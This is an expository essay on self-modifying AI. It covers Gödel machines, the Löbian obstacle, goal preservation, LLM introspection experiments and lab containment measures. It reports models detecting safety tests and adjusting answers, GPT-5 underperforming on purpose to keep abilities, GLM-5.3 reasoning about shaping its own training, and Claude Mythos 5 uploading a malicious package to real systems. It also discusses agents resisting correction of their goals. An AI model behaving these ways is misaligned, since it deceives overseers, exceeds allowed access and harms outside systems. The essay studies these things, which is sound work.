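Yang predicts that agents with such records will assign tasks, judge their own reliability and recover from failures better than agents that must infer who they are and what they can do from the current conversation. Testing this prediction would require varying what agents know about themselves, which the Hyperagents experiments did not do. To find out whether the records also help agents improve themselves, researchers would have to give agents with and without the records the same budget for modifications and compare their successors.

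## What must a system know about itself to trust its own changes?

Yang's agent would find out how good its predictions were only after making a change. A Gödel machine must prove that a change is an improvement before making it, so it needs to know far more about itself than agents that rely on tests do.

### The Gödel machine

The machine in Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) starts with two programs that share a computer. One deals with the environment by any ordinary method, and the other searches for proofs. The machine can rewrite both.

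The proof searcher starts from axioms, which are statements that it can use without proving them. They describe:

- how each hardware instruction changes the contents of memory
- the machine's own initial code
- what the designers know about how the environment responds
- rewards and costs, including the cost of computing time
- the utility function, which defines the machine's goal, usually the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life
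- the standard rules of arithmetic, probability and text handling.

The searcher generates pairs, each made up of a new program and a proof. It looks for a proof of a "target theorem", which has the form

u(switch to the new program at time t) > u(carry on unchanged at time t)

where u is expected utility. If it finds one before time t, the machine waits until t and hands control to the new program, which can overwrite almost everything, including the proof searcher. If t is too close or has already passed, the machine doesn't switch, because the proof applied only to that moment.

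Including the machine's code among its own axioms causes no infinite regress, for the same reason that a program can print itself. But the code would be useless to the searcher without the hardware axioms, which connect it to what the computer does. The line `CUTOFF = 16`, for example, implies nothing about running time on its own. One of Schmidhuber's example axioms states that the instruction pointer, which records the program's current position, goes up by one at each step unless the program jumps elsewhere. From the code and many such axioms, the searcher can deduce how the machine will behave, or would behave if changed. A Gödel machine therefore has both a self-description and a functional self-model.

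Suppose a Gödel machine sorts lists and considers raising the length at which it changes sorting methods from 16 items to 108. It would have to deduce from its code and the hardware axioms how many steps each method takes, and from the environment axioms how often lists of 16 to 108 items turn up. It would then have to prove that the time saved outweighs any loss from making the change. It needn't calculate the exact utility of changing the cutoff or of keeping it, as long as it can prove which is higher.

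The machine can also turn observations of its own memory into theorems, since running a program is sometimes the fastest way to find its output. Some values, such as the current position of the reading routine, change while the machine reads them, so the design does not allow it to read them directly. The machine can sometimes deduce these values from its code.

### What "globally optimal" means

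Schmidhuber proves that every switch the machine makes is globally optimal. If the machine carries on unchanged, it keeps searching, so the utility of carrying on already includes any better program it would find later. Suppose one new program would earn 100 units of reward, and another minute of searching would reduce the reward by 1 unit but find a program that earns 150. Carrying on is then worth 149, so the target theorem for the first program is false, and the machine should wait.

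The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but the argument needs a stronger assumption, because a consistent theory can still prove false statements. If the axioms are wrong about the hardware or the environment, the machine can prove that a harmful change is good.

"Globally optimal" also means only that switching now is better than continuing with the present searcher. There may be a better program that the machine can't prove to be better from its axioms, or whose proof would take too long to find. Schmidhuber's initial searcher divides its time among proof-generating programs according to probabilities set in advance. If each instruction is one of 10 equally likely possibilities, a program of 20 instructions has a probability of 10⁻²⁰, and finding its proof can take around 10²⁰ times as long as running that program alone. Schmidhuber calls the search asymptotically optimal because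 this factor doesn't grow as problems get harder. The machine may later replace its searcher with a faster one, but only after proving that the switch is worthwhile.

Zhang and colleagues show that their introspective program is equivalent to a Gödel machine, given a suitable choice of evaluator and editing step. They conclude that the optimality theorem also applies to their program. If it does, the same conditions apply too.

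### Judging a successor by how it decides

To prove that a change is good, a system has to show something about what its successor will do. It usually can't do this by working out each of the successor's actions in advance. If a chess program could work out every move of a stronger successor in the time available, it could play those moves itself and wouldn't need the successor.

According to *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), the system needs to be confident that its future self will apply its intelligence to the same goals, but it doesn't need to predict exactly what that future self will do. Researchers call this Vingean reflection, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. It requires an abstract model of what the future self aims at and how it chooses. For example, a program can approve a new sorting method without predicting its output for any particular list, if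 it can prove that the output always contains the same items as the input, in the right order.

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, examine this question using a simple agent that has a fallback action, such as doing nothing. A component called the suggester can propose another action, together with a proof in some theory T that this action's expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. The agent checks the proof and takes the suggested action if the proof is valid. Otherwise, it takes the fallback. The agent can therefore use a clever suggester without having to trust it.

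Now suppose that the suggested action is to install a successor with the same design. The agent can prove from the successor's code that the successor will always take either its own fallback action or an action that T proves to be at least as good, without knowing which action this will be. If the new fallback is at least as good as the old one, the only missing step is from "T proves that the action is good" to "the action is good".

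### Löb's theorem

The missing step looks harmless, since the designers chose T because they believe what it proves. But the agent also reasons in T, so T would have to prove the following for every statement φ about how good an action is:

Prov(φ) → φ

This means "if T proves φ, then φ is true". In 1955 the logician Martin Löb published a theorem about such statements. It applies to any theory that has a computable list of axioms and includes basic arithmetic:

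If T proves Prov(φ) → φ, then T proves φ.

The theorem follows from Gödel's result that a consistent theory of this type can't prove its own consistency:

1. Suppose that T proves Prov(φ) → φ.
2. Add "φ is false" to T as a new axiom. The enlarged theory proves that T doesn't prove φ.
3. If T doesn't prove φ, adding "φ is false" to T can't cause a contradiction. The enlarged theory can prove this too, so it proves its own consistency.
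4. By Gödel's result, the enlarged theory is inconsistent. T therefore rules out "φ is false", which means that T proves φ.

If T proved Prov(φ) → φ for every φ, it would do so for "0 = 1", and by Löb's theorem it would then prove that 0 = 1. A consistent T therefore can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true. *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026) applies this to a series of growing systems and finds that the same limit applies to each system's own theory.

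Restricting φ to statements about the successor's actions doesn't help. As Fallenstein and Soares point out, T would then prove that every possible action is at least as good as the successor's fallback, which would make the fallback the worst action available. The agent can't use this argument to approve even an exact copy of itself.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle. They were studying tiling agents, whose important properties repeat from one version to the next, like tiles across a floor.

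According to Fallenstein and Soares, the obstacle affects both sides of a Gödel machine's target theorem, the theorem that switching programs now has higher utility than carrying on. The machine can't prove that a successor with the same theory will accept only good changes. It also can't rule out that its own theory is inconsistent. If it were, the machine might later accept any program, including, by luck, the best one. So it can't prove that switching now would be better.

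This obstacle doesn't block every change. Schmidhuber mentions an environment where the best strategy is to press a lever over and over. Suppose each press takes a second and earns 1 unit, nothing earns more, and 1,000 seconds remain. A program that only presses the lever earns 1,000 units if it starts now. If the machine spends one more second searching, it can earn at most 999, whatever it accepts later. The machine can therefore prove that switching is better without trusting any future proof. The obstacle matters when the successor will go on to approve changes of its own, as it must in a long series of self-improvements.

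### The button that never gets pressed

Designers could try to avoid the obstacle by adding the axiom "whatever this theory proves is true" to T. The resulting theory is inconsistent by Löb's theorem, and Fallenstein and Soares show how this approach could go wrong in practice.

Suppose an agent's only goal is to press a button at some point, no matter when. At each step it can press the button or wait, and waiting leaves the agent and its situation unchanged. It reasons that if it waits, at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that it will press it later. Since it trusts its future proofs, it concludes that the button will be pressed either way, and waits. It reasons the same way at every later step and never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox.

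An agent that uses ordinary set theory can't complete this argument, because it can't assume that its future proofs are correct. It therefore takes its fallback action, which in this example is to press the button. A good solution to the Löbian obstacle must let agents approve safe successors without letting them put off acting forever.

### Ways round the obstacle

One solution is to use a slightly weaker theory in each successor. Let T₀ be ordinary set theory, and let each later theory add one rule to the theory before it:

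Tₙ₊₁ = Tₙ + "whatever Tₙ proves is true"

An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅, and so on. After seven changes the agent uses T₀ and can't justify another change this way. Myhill's machines instead moved to stronger theories that they couldn't prove consistent.

Benja Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of theories, each of which proves only true statements and can prove that the next theory is right about statements of a certain form. In these statements, something holds at every time, and a computer can check each time separately. "The AI never destroys the world" has this form if a computer can check whether the world still exists at any given time. "The agent will eventually press the button" doesn't, because no check at a single time could show it to be false. An agent using this sequence can therefore change itself without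 limit, but it can trust its successors only about statements of this form. Fallenstein and Soares show that some goals fit the restriction, such as maximising a computable total of rewards in which later rewards count for less.

The forum post *Working through a small tiling result* changes what the agent has to prove. A program must decide whether to accept chocolate and which successor programs to accept, and its designers want it and every successor in turn to accept chocolate. Call a program good if it accepts chocolate and accepts only good successors. A program that accepts only successors it can prove good can't accept itself, because it would have to prove that whatever it can prove good really is good.

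The post's new definition calls a program good if it accepts chocolate and every successor it accepts is *provably* good. The program can now accept itself, since it accepts a successor only when it has a proof that the successor is good. But the definition guarantees only that proofs will exist, so people still have to decide whether to trust the theory. The method is also brittle, because the program rejects an otherwise similar one that accepts successors after proving only that a proof exists.

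Designers could also prevent the agent from modifying its verifier. A reader commenting on *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for research on tiling agents, suggested assuming a "fixed meta level". Each successor would then have to do its tasks well, but wouldn't have to judge later successors. Lu's learning agent had a protected check like this. However, the system can't repair or speed up a verifier it can't modify.

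Limiting the length of proofs isn't enough to escape Löb's theorem, because a version of it holds for short proofs too. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) applies this version to a program that reads its opponent's code and cooperates if it finds a sufficiently short proof that the opponent will cooperate. When two copies meet, each will cooperate if such a proof exists. This version of the theorem implies that the proof exists if the length limit is high enough, so both cooperate.

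### Trust without certainty

An agent could also assign probabilities to statements instead of proving them. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. This removes the obstacle posed by the theorem, but the procrastination paradox may remain. Fallenstein and Soares report that the paradox arises in almost the same form in an early probabilistic system.

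Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced a more developed approach, logical induction, in 2016. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that it hasn't yet had time to prove or refute. For example, it might initially give a 10% chance that a distant digit of π is 7. It treats probabilities as prices for bets, and adjusts them so that no efficient betting strategy can keep making money from it.

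Logical inductors come to trust their future selves in a limited sense. If an inductor learns that it will later assign a statement a probability of 90%, its present probability also moves towards 90%. But a reply to the chocolate post points out that this holds only in the long run and allows a finite number of bad judgements. An agent about to make an irreversible change needs a stronger guarantee, because its judgement about that particular change has to be right.

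*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) proves a tiling result for agents that maximise expected utility. For each possible observation, the agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility, judged by the beliefs it started with. The result is that, under certain assumptions, the agent never prefers a self-modifying action to the best ordinary one.

The agent only has to know that its later actions will follow the same rule, not what those actions will be. Suppose it will have to choose between A and B, and can rewrite itself now so that it must choose A. If A turns out to be better, the agent gains nothing from the rewrite, because it would have chosen A anyway by following the rule, and if B is better, the rewrite does harm.

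The assumptions are demanding. Each modification can change the response to only one observation. The agent must also know or overestimate how good its best future action will be before it knows which action that is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you find it. They add that logical induction doesn't yet support a satisfactory version of this decision rule, partly because an inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything.

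A later research note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, allows the agent's estimate of its future performance to be wrong by some amount ε. Self-modification can then look better than the best ordinary action by at most ε. The note also describes a learning agent whose average error shrinks to zero. This guarantee does not rule out rare disasters, because one disastrous mistake in a million decisions hardly affects the average. It also requires either further assumptions about how the agent's choices depend on one another or forcing the agent to keep exploring, which has its own risks.

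### Which agents keep their goals?

An agent can reason perfectly about its successor and still create one with a different goal. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) asked which agents would do this if they could rewrite themselves at any time. They set aside the problem of proof and assumed that each agent chooses the best action by its own standard and knows what each modification does.

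In their main example, a chess-playing agent discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible value. Suppose that it currently wins 60% of its games, and that it would win only 5% after the change because it would no longer have any reason to play well. Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of agent, which would value the options like this:

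| Agent | Judges future games by | Expects future moves to come from | Value per game if it rewrites its goal | Value per game if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goal it will have then | Its current way of playing | 1 | 0.6 |
| Ignorant | Its current goal | Its current way of playing | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Realistic | Its current goal | The way it will play then | 0.05 | 0.6 |

The hedonistic agent rewrites its goal, and a better self-model wouldn't stop it. Everitt and colleagues show that it does so even if it correctly predicts how it will act. The ignorant agent is indifferent to modifying itself, so it may damage itself by accident. Only the realistic agent has a reason to refuse such changes. Everitt and colleagues prove that if it starts with an optimal policy, its actions remain optimal by its original goal after every modification it makes.

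To keep its goal, an agent therefore needs both a functional self-model and a rule that it judges changes by its current goal. It must also use the self-model when judging those changes, since Everitt and colleagues note that an agent could understand the effects of self-modification and still choose in the ignorant way. The Gödel machine is realistic in this sense because it can change its utility function only after proving that the change is better according to the old one.

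A realistic agent may still cheat. The theorem doesn't prevent the chess agent from altering the chess program to report wins that never happened. The agent also preserves any mistakes in its goal. If its designers specified the wrong utility function, it will resist their attempts to correct it. If they wanted it to learn better values over time, it may modify itself to stop learning them.

### Testing instead of proving

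A system that tests its changes, as current self-improving agents do, needs only write access and an evaluation signal. It doesn't need axioms about its hardware or a theory to reason in, but it has no guarantee about behaviour that the tests don't cover.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov et al., 2026) compares the two approaches and proves that no algorithm can always give an answer and accept all real improvements and no other changes. As in the proof of Rice's theorem, a proposed successor can run the algorithm on its own code and then behave in a way that makes the answer wrong. Randomizing the algorithm doesn't help if its chance of error must stay below a third.

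A system that requires proof that each change is an improvement accepts only real improvements, as long as its axioms are true. But it misses infinitely many others, because a computer can list every provable improvement but not every real one. For example, if the present program runs forever without answering, a successor that answers correctly is an improvement, but there may be no proof that the present program never stops.

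A system that tests a limited number of candidates for a limited time can always find an improvement among them if there is one, as measured by the tests. The self-referential trick no longer works, because a candidate that runs the whole testing procedure inside itself exceeds the time limit. But the test score can rise while true performance falls. Moser and colleagues construct a series of programs in which this happens at every step. With ten tasks, it goes like this:

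| Version | Correct within the time limit | Correct but too slow | Wrong | Test score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each version speeds up one task and abandons another. The test records the speedup but misses the loss, because the abandoned task already exceeded the time limit. No deception is involved. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the tests with a longer limit, which would reveal the loss.

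Some changes take too long to test. Schmidhuber points out that if an agent's goal is to maximise reward over its whole life, fully testing one way of behaving would use up that life. One of his earlier systems instead checked at intervals whether reward was coming in faster, and undid recent changes if it wasn't. That works only for changes the system can survive and reverse, whereas a proof can rule out a fatal change before the system makes it.

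A system can also combine the two methods, using proofs for what it must never get wrong and tests for the rest. A sorting program might prove that a new version always returns the same items in the right order, then run timed trials to see whether it is faster. The proof requires the new version's code and a theory of what that code does, but not a model of its speed.

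## When does a system know that what it is changing is itself?

A Gödel machine can reason about itself because its designers included its own code in its axioms. If they had included a different machine's code by mistake, its proofs would still be valid, but they would be about that other machine. It might then rewrite itself because of a theorem that was true only of the other machine. Self-location, which is knowing that a program is oneself, is therefore different from knowing what the program does.

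### The shopper with the torn sack

In 1979 the philosopher John Perry described how he once pushed his cart around a supermarket, following a trail of spilled sugar to find the shopper with the torn sack. The trail got thicker with each lap, and eventually he realised that the sack was in his own cart.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Consciousness* (2017) explains, Perry knew from the start that the shopper with the torn sack of sugar was making a mess, but did not realize that he was the shopper. Even learning that the oldest philosopher in the shop was spilling sugar might not have made him check his cart, if he wrongly believed that the older philosopher W. V. Quine was at the deli counter. He stopped only when he came to believe "I am making a mess". David Lewis extended the idea by imagining two gods who each know every true proposition about their world, but not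 which of the two they are.

A self-modifying agent can be in Perry's position. Suppose it has 10 minutes left and reads a log showing that agent 7 fails whenever it starts the full test suite with less than 20 minutes left. It can predict that agent 7 would fail if it started the tests with 10 minutes left, but this gives it a reason to skip them only if it knows that it is agent 7. Until then, it has an accurate model of itself but lacks self-location.

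Some philosophers doubt that thoughts about "I" are special. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that cases like Perry's show only that explanations of action depend on how someone thinks of a thing. For example, a person who wants to phone Superman won't dial Clark Kent's number unless they know the two are the same man. If this is right, agent 7 needs a usable link between the name in the log and the process whose next step it controls, but it doesn't need a special concept of self.

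Sometimes the link doesn't have to be represented at all. A robot's sensor reading may mean "wall one metre ahead" without mentioning the robot, and this is enough while the robot is the only one using it. If the robot sends the reading to other robots, it has to add whose path the wall is in. Brian Cantwell Smith, the designer of 3-Lisp, examined this dependence on circumstances in *Varieties of Self-Reference* (1986). He distinguished three kinds of self-reference:

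- autonymy, in which a system has a name for itself as a single thing
- introspection, in which it has access to its own internal workings
- reflection, in which it can step back and consider itself as an agent in a wider world.

Perry needed something like the third kind, because he had to recognize himself in a scene he had been thinking about from the outside.

### Having the code and knowing whose it is

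Self-description and self-location can occur in any combination:

| | Knows what it is, or that the code is its own | Doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Has its own code | An agent that edits its own repository after its prompt identifies the files as its own | A self-printing program |
| Doesn't have its own code | A language model that knows which model it is but can't read its weights | The routine that tunes a sorting cutoff by guessing |

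The self-printing program contains its complete text, but nothing in it identifies the text as its own. The guessing routine changes the right program only because its programmer connected it to the right number.

One more sentence in the first hyperagent's prompt would have identified the files as its own. But such a sentence can be false, for instance if an engineer points the agent to a backup copy that never runs. The agent would then edit the backup and wrongly expect its own behavior to change.

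An agent can test whether the file it is changing is its own by adding a harmless marker, such as a new version number in its start-up message, then restarting and looking for the marker. The test works only if a note about the marker survives the restart. Perry could have run a similar test by standing still and seeing whether the trail stopped growing.

### What language models can report about themselves

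A language model can usually name its type and its maker. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, points out that a model may correctly call itself a transformer, the standard design for language models, only because it was trained to. Such an answer can show self-location but doesn't require the model to examine itself.

The Situational Awareness Dataset of 2024, an early benchmark, has more than 13,000 questions. Some cover facts about language models, while others ask models to predict their own behaviour, recognise text they have written, or tell a test from real use. A model can learn the facts by reading about AI, and it can tell a test from real use by combining clues in the prompt with general knowledge of how developers test models. Only the questions that ask a model to predict its own behaviour directly measure a functional self-model, and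 a model may do well even on these by guessing what a typical AI model would do.

In *Looking Inward* (2024), researchers trained one model to predict properties of its own answers to hypothetical questions, and trained other models on the same data about the first model's behaviour. The first model predicted itself better than the others did. When the researchers changed its behaviour, its predictions changed too. General facts about AI can't explain the first model's advantage, so it is good evidence of a functional self-model.

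Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models can describe habits acquired in training even if the training examples never describe them. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of the experiments on open models. In one, they trained a model on examples of choosing options such as a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller certain one, then asked it questions such as whether it preferred risk or safety. In another, they trained a model to write insecure code and asked how secure its code was. In the third, they trained models to get another speaker to say a secret word, then asked them about the word.

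Bozoukov and colleagues also looked for the smallest change that would produce both a habit and a correct description of it. A full adjustment to a table of weights with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns has 16 million numbers. A rank-1 adjustment builds the whole table by multiplying one column by one row, so training sets only 8,000 numbers. They tried this at a single layer of the model. They also tried a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal activity. The table shows how often the models' answers counted as self-aware:

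| Habit | Larger adjustment at all layers | Rank-1 adjustment at one layer | One trained steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Insecure code | 82% | 85% | 87% |
| Secret word "ring" | 72% | 66% | 66% |
| Secret word "spring" | 68% | 56% | 61% |

Since one vector is enough, the self-knowledge may be very shallow. A push towards risk could make a model both choose gambles and answer "risk" when asked about its preferences. The vectors for risky choices and insecure code pointed in almost unrelated directions. When Bozoukov and colleagues used the vectors for one habit to produce self-aware answers about the other, they succeeded only 10–22% of the time. By the definition used here, each vector supports a functional self-model for a few questions about one habit, but there is no sign that the model can describe itself more generally.

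### Detecting an injected concept

To test whether models can report on their internal activity, Lindsey changed that activity directly. For "bread", for example, Lindsey recorded a model's activity after the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activity after similar prompts about other words. The difference is a list of numbers that represents the concept. Lindsey then added these numbers to the model's activity while asking the model whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about.

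A successful report had to be accurate and depend on the state it described. The model also had to detect the injection before mentioning the concept, since otherwise it could have inferred the answer from its own words. The report was also supposed to come from an internal record that the thought was present. If an injection simply makes a model complete "I am thinking about" with "love", the model needn't have detected anything beforehand. Lindsey had only indirect evidence that reports met this last condition.

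At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time, and it never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. Injections didn't make it more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions, so a general bias toward yes doesn't explain its successes. But the results depended heavily on the explanation in the prompt. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of the 50 responses suggested that the model was aware of the injected concept.

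Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to self-location. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into a model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally called it an accident. If Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the model's earlier activity, the model accepted the inserted word as its own, so its answer depended partly on its earlier internal state.

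Later work found signs of the same ability in open models. *Latent Introspection* (2026) studied a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that by default denies that a concept has been injected. The probabilities it assigned to possible answers still changed when an injection was present. They carried up to 1.66 of the log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits needed to identify perfectly which of nine concepts the researchers had injected. Two larger models also showed the effect.

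But *Latent Introspection* also describes a less favourable replication, in which models reported injections but couldn't reliably tell them apart from comparable changes to the input text. The models may have detected something unusual without any information about whether it was in the text or in themselves. The grading rules in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) are meant to separate the two cases by rejecting answers such as "Yes, I detect a cloud", which could refer to an object rather than a thought. But these rules only check wording, so they can't establish where the model's information came from.

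These experiments measure a model's access to its current state, which is only part of a functional self-model. A model that detects an injected concept may still be unable to predict how the injection will affect its later answers.

### Knowing where one is

Situational awareness also includes a model's knowledge of its circumstances. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Kimi K2.6 recognised a safety test and adjusted its responses 60% of the time, compared with 39% for GLM 5.1 and 17% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. A model can do this with general knowledge of what safety tests look like, without predicting its own behaviour.

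The opposite mistake is to treat the real world as a test. In September 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated.

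Anthropic then showed separate instances of Mythos 5 the tool outputs from the incident, one at a time and without the earlier context. These instances judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. During the long task in which the incident occurred, the model clearly recognised evidence of the real internet in only 1% of cases, called its surroundings simulated in 72%, and didn't address the question in 27%.

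Perry stopped as soon as he understood his situation, but Mythos 5 often did not. Anthropic reran the model from a point just before it committed to the upload and added stronger evidence that the internet was real. The share of runs in which the model acknowledged that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in about 45% of runs. After an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet, it never continued by the original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload the package. The forum post *Training agents on the aftermath of their actions* distinguishes knowing the consequences of an action from giving that knowledge weight when choosing what to do.

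A model's beliefs about its situation are hard to establish by asking it. In July 2026, Anthropic concluded from Claude models' stated reasoning that they had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. Anthropic later wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on those statements. Mythos 5, for instance, acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time when a follow-up question described the answer as private, and 13% of the time otherwise.

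### Influencing one's own training

Most language models can't read or edit their own weights, but their behaviour influences how training changes those weights.

Suppose a model has a single parameter θ. It chooses action A with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and otherwise chooses B. A simple form of reinforcement learning, with a step size of 1, updates θ like this after a reward r:

- after A, θ becomes θ + r(1 − p)
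- after B, θ becomes θ − rp.

If θ starts at 0, the model is equally likely to choose A or B. Suppose either action earns a reward of 1. Choosing A raises θ to 0.5, which makes the model 62% likely to choose A next time. Choosing B lowers θ to −0.5, which makes it 38% likely to choose A. The model's choice determines the direction of the change, even though the model has no access to θ or its own code.

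Every model that learns from its own actions has this kind of influence, whether or not it represents anything about itself. To use this influence deliberately, a model must represent that its actions may affect training, that training makes rewarded actions more likely, and that it is the model being trained. The first two can come from general knowledge about AI, while the third is self-location. None requires information about particular weights.

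In October 2026, Højmark and Newman of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found that GLM-5.3 occasionally considered how its actions would affect future models (*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*). For example, it sometimes reasoned that training could reinforce a misaligned action and make similar actions more likely later. The researchers had not tried to elicit this reasoning, and the tasks didn't mention training or future models. Their best guess is that it developed from elaborate thinking about rewards during reinforcement learning.

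Højmark and Newman call this update-aware reasoning. In their examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to protect goals it believed its developers wanted. They warn that a model could protect bad goals in the same way, by behaving well during training so that training doesn't change them. The examples show that the model thought about its influence on training, but not that it changed the outcome.

A model can also affect how it is modified by influencing the people who make that decision. Apollo Research reports in *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* that GPT-5 sometimes underperformed on purpose during tests to avoid losing abilities it needed for a long-term goal.

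Such attempts can fail if the model misunderstands its situation. OpenAI gives the example of a test in which a model is supposed to refuse dangerous instructions. The model may recognise that this is an alignment test but wrongly conclude that obeying will earn a reward. If it then obeyed to preserve its present behaviour, training could push it in the opposite direction.

### What does "itself" refer to?

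The future models that GLM-5.3 reasoned about would have different weights from its own. *Training agents on the aftermath of their actions* notes that models sometimes describe such successors as future versions of themselves. Whether they are right depends on what has to stay the same for a successor to count as the same system.

Different criteria for what counts as the same system can give different answers even when the weights don't change. The instances of Mythos 5 that judged most outputs to be real had the same weights as the one in the incident, but they lacked its record of earlier actions. Software also condensed that record twice during the run to save space. Before the record was condensed the second time, the model almost never acknowledged real-world effects when Anthropic asked about them. Immediately afterwards, it did so about 40% of the time. Mythos 5 was one system throughout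 if identified by its weights but several if identified by its memory, and a prediction based on one of those could be badly wrong about another.

In *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, Perrier (2026) asks what happens if a system can also change the tests by which it recognises itself. Perrier writes U for an update to the system, R for its method of describing itself, and D for its tests for telling features apart. RU is the result when the system updates and then describes itself, and UR is the result when it describes itself and then applies the update to the description.

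For example, suppose a system stores its speed score, 3, in slot 1 and its accuracy score, 5, in slot 2. It describes itself by copying slot 1 and writing 0 in slot 2. The two orders then give these descriptions:

| Update | Update, then describe | Describe, then update |
|---|---|---|
| Double both scores | (6, 0) | (6, 0) |
| Swap the slots | (5, 0) | (0, 3) |

Doubling the scores leaves the test "speed is in slot 1" intact, so the order of updating and testing doesn't matter. Swapping the slots disrupts the test, and the two descriptions disagree. Perrier proves that if the self-description R is built from the tests D and from operations that the update U doesn't affect, then UR − RU is a sum of terms that each contain UD − DU. An update that interferes with the tests therefore also interferes with the self-description, unless these terms are zero or cancel out.

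Perrier concludes that such a system generally has an identity only relative to something an observer treats as fixed. For ordinary software, this might be a version history or a cryptographic signature. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, it could be the set of benchmark tasks. Two versions may count as the same system if the comparison covers only their behaviour, but as different systems if it also includes the tests they use on themselves.

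Perrier also compares this result to the liar paradox ("This sentence is false"). The comparison seems too strong, because two different descriptions need not contradict each other. After the swap, (5, 0) is a correct copy of what slot 1 now contains. The system goes wrong only if it still interprets that number as its speed. A record of the swap would correct the mistake, provided the swap left the record intact.

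Copying creates a further problem. Suppose there are two identical copies of a sorting program, and one raises its cutoff to 108 while the other replaces merge sort. Both pass every test the original used to recognise its successors, so those tests can't determine which copy continues the original. If only one can replace the original, the choice has to come from another rule, such as an operator's instruction about which file to run next.

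## What does this imply for controlling self-modifying systems?

An operator can choose which of two modified copies runs next even if neither copy has any knowledge of itself. Developers could also try to control self-modification by limiting a system's knowledge, but this would be less effective than it seems.

### Withholding self-knowledge

A system can improve itself with only write access and an evaluation signal, so withholding self-knowledge can slow self-modification but doesn't prevent it. In the earlier example, a system with a rough self-model needed about 7 trials per improvement, and a system without one needed 100. The extra trials matter much more if each takes a day than if each takes a second.

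Self-knowledge is also hard to withhold. A system that receives its own test results can build a self-model from them, as the hyperagents did in their memory file.

Limiting write access and the evaluation signal is more direct. A program can't change its sorting cutoff without write access. If it has write access but gets no timings, it can still change the cutoff but can't tell whether the change helped.

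Both limits can have gaps. A language model that can't edit its weights still influences how training changes them, and an agent that can't edit a program may suggest a change that an engineer then makes. Removing the score may not remove selection. Tierra didn't score its programs, but the ones that copied themselves quickly still spread.

### Containing and halting models

OpenAI's recent safety measures include limits of both kinds. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stronger isolation for model-written code, more barriers between research systems and the internet, and fewer standing privileges (permissions that are always in force). It also reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. Such a pause stops both the evaluation signal and the changes to the weights.

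OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during research because it can't yet rely on alignment (training models to behave as intended) alone to prevent harm. Once staff use a model for real work, it can reach the internet, OpenAI's source code and internal infrastructure, so the limits on write access loosen. If that work includes the software that trains the next model, the current model could indirectly change its successor.

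OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also stops it if the system itself fails. 日本時事新聞 reports that the infrastructure that runs the models does the halting, so stopping a model doesn't depend on a stop function in each researcher's program. This is useful for self-modifying programs, since even a random edit could delete a stop function inside them.

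Deciding to stop a system can take much longer than stopping it. When a research model gained limited internet access in September 2026, monitoring detected it within 15 minutes and a person began a review 3 minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI expects its teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

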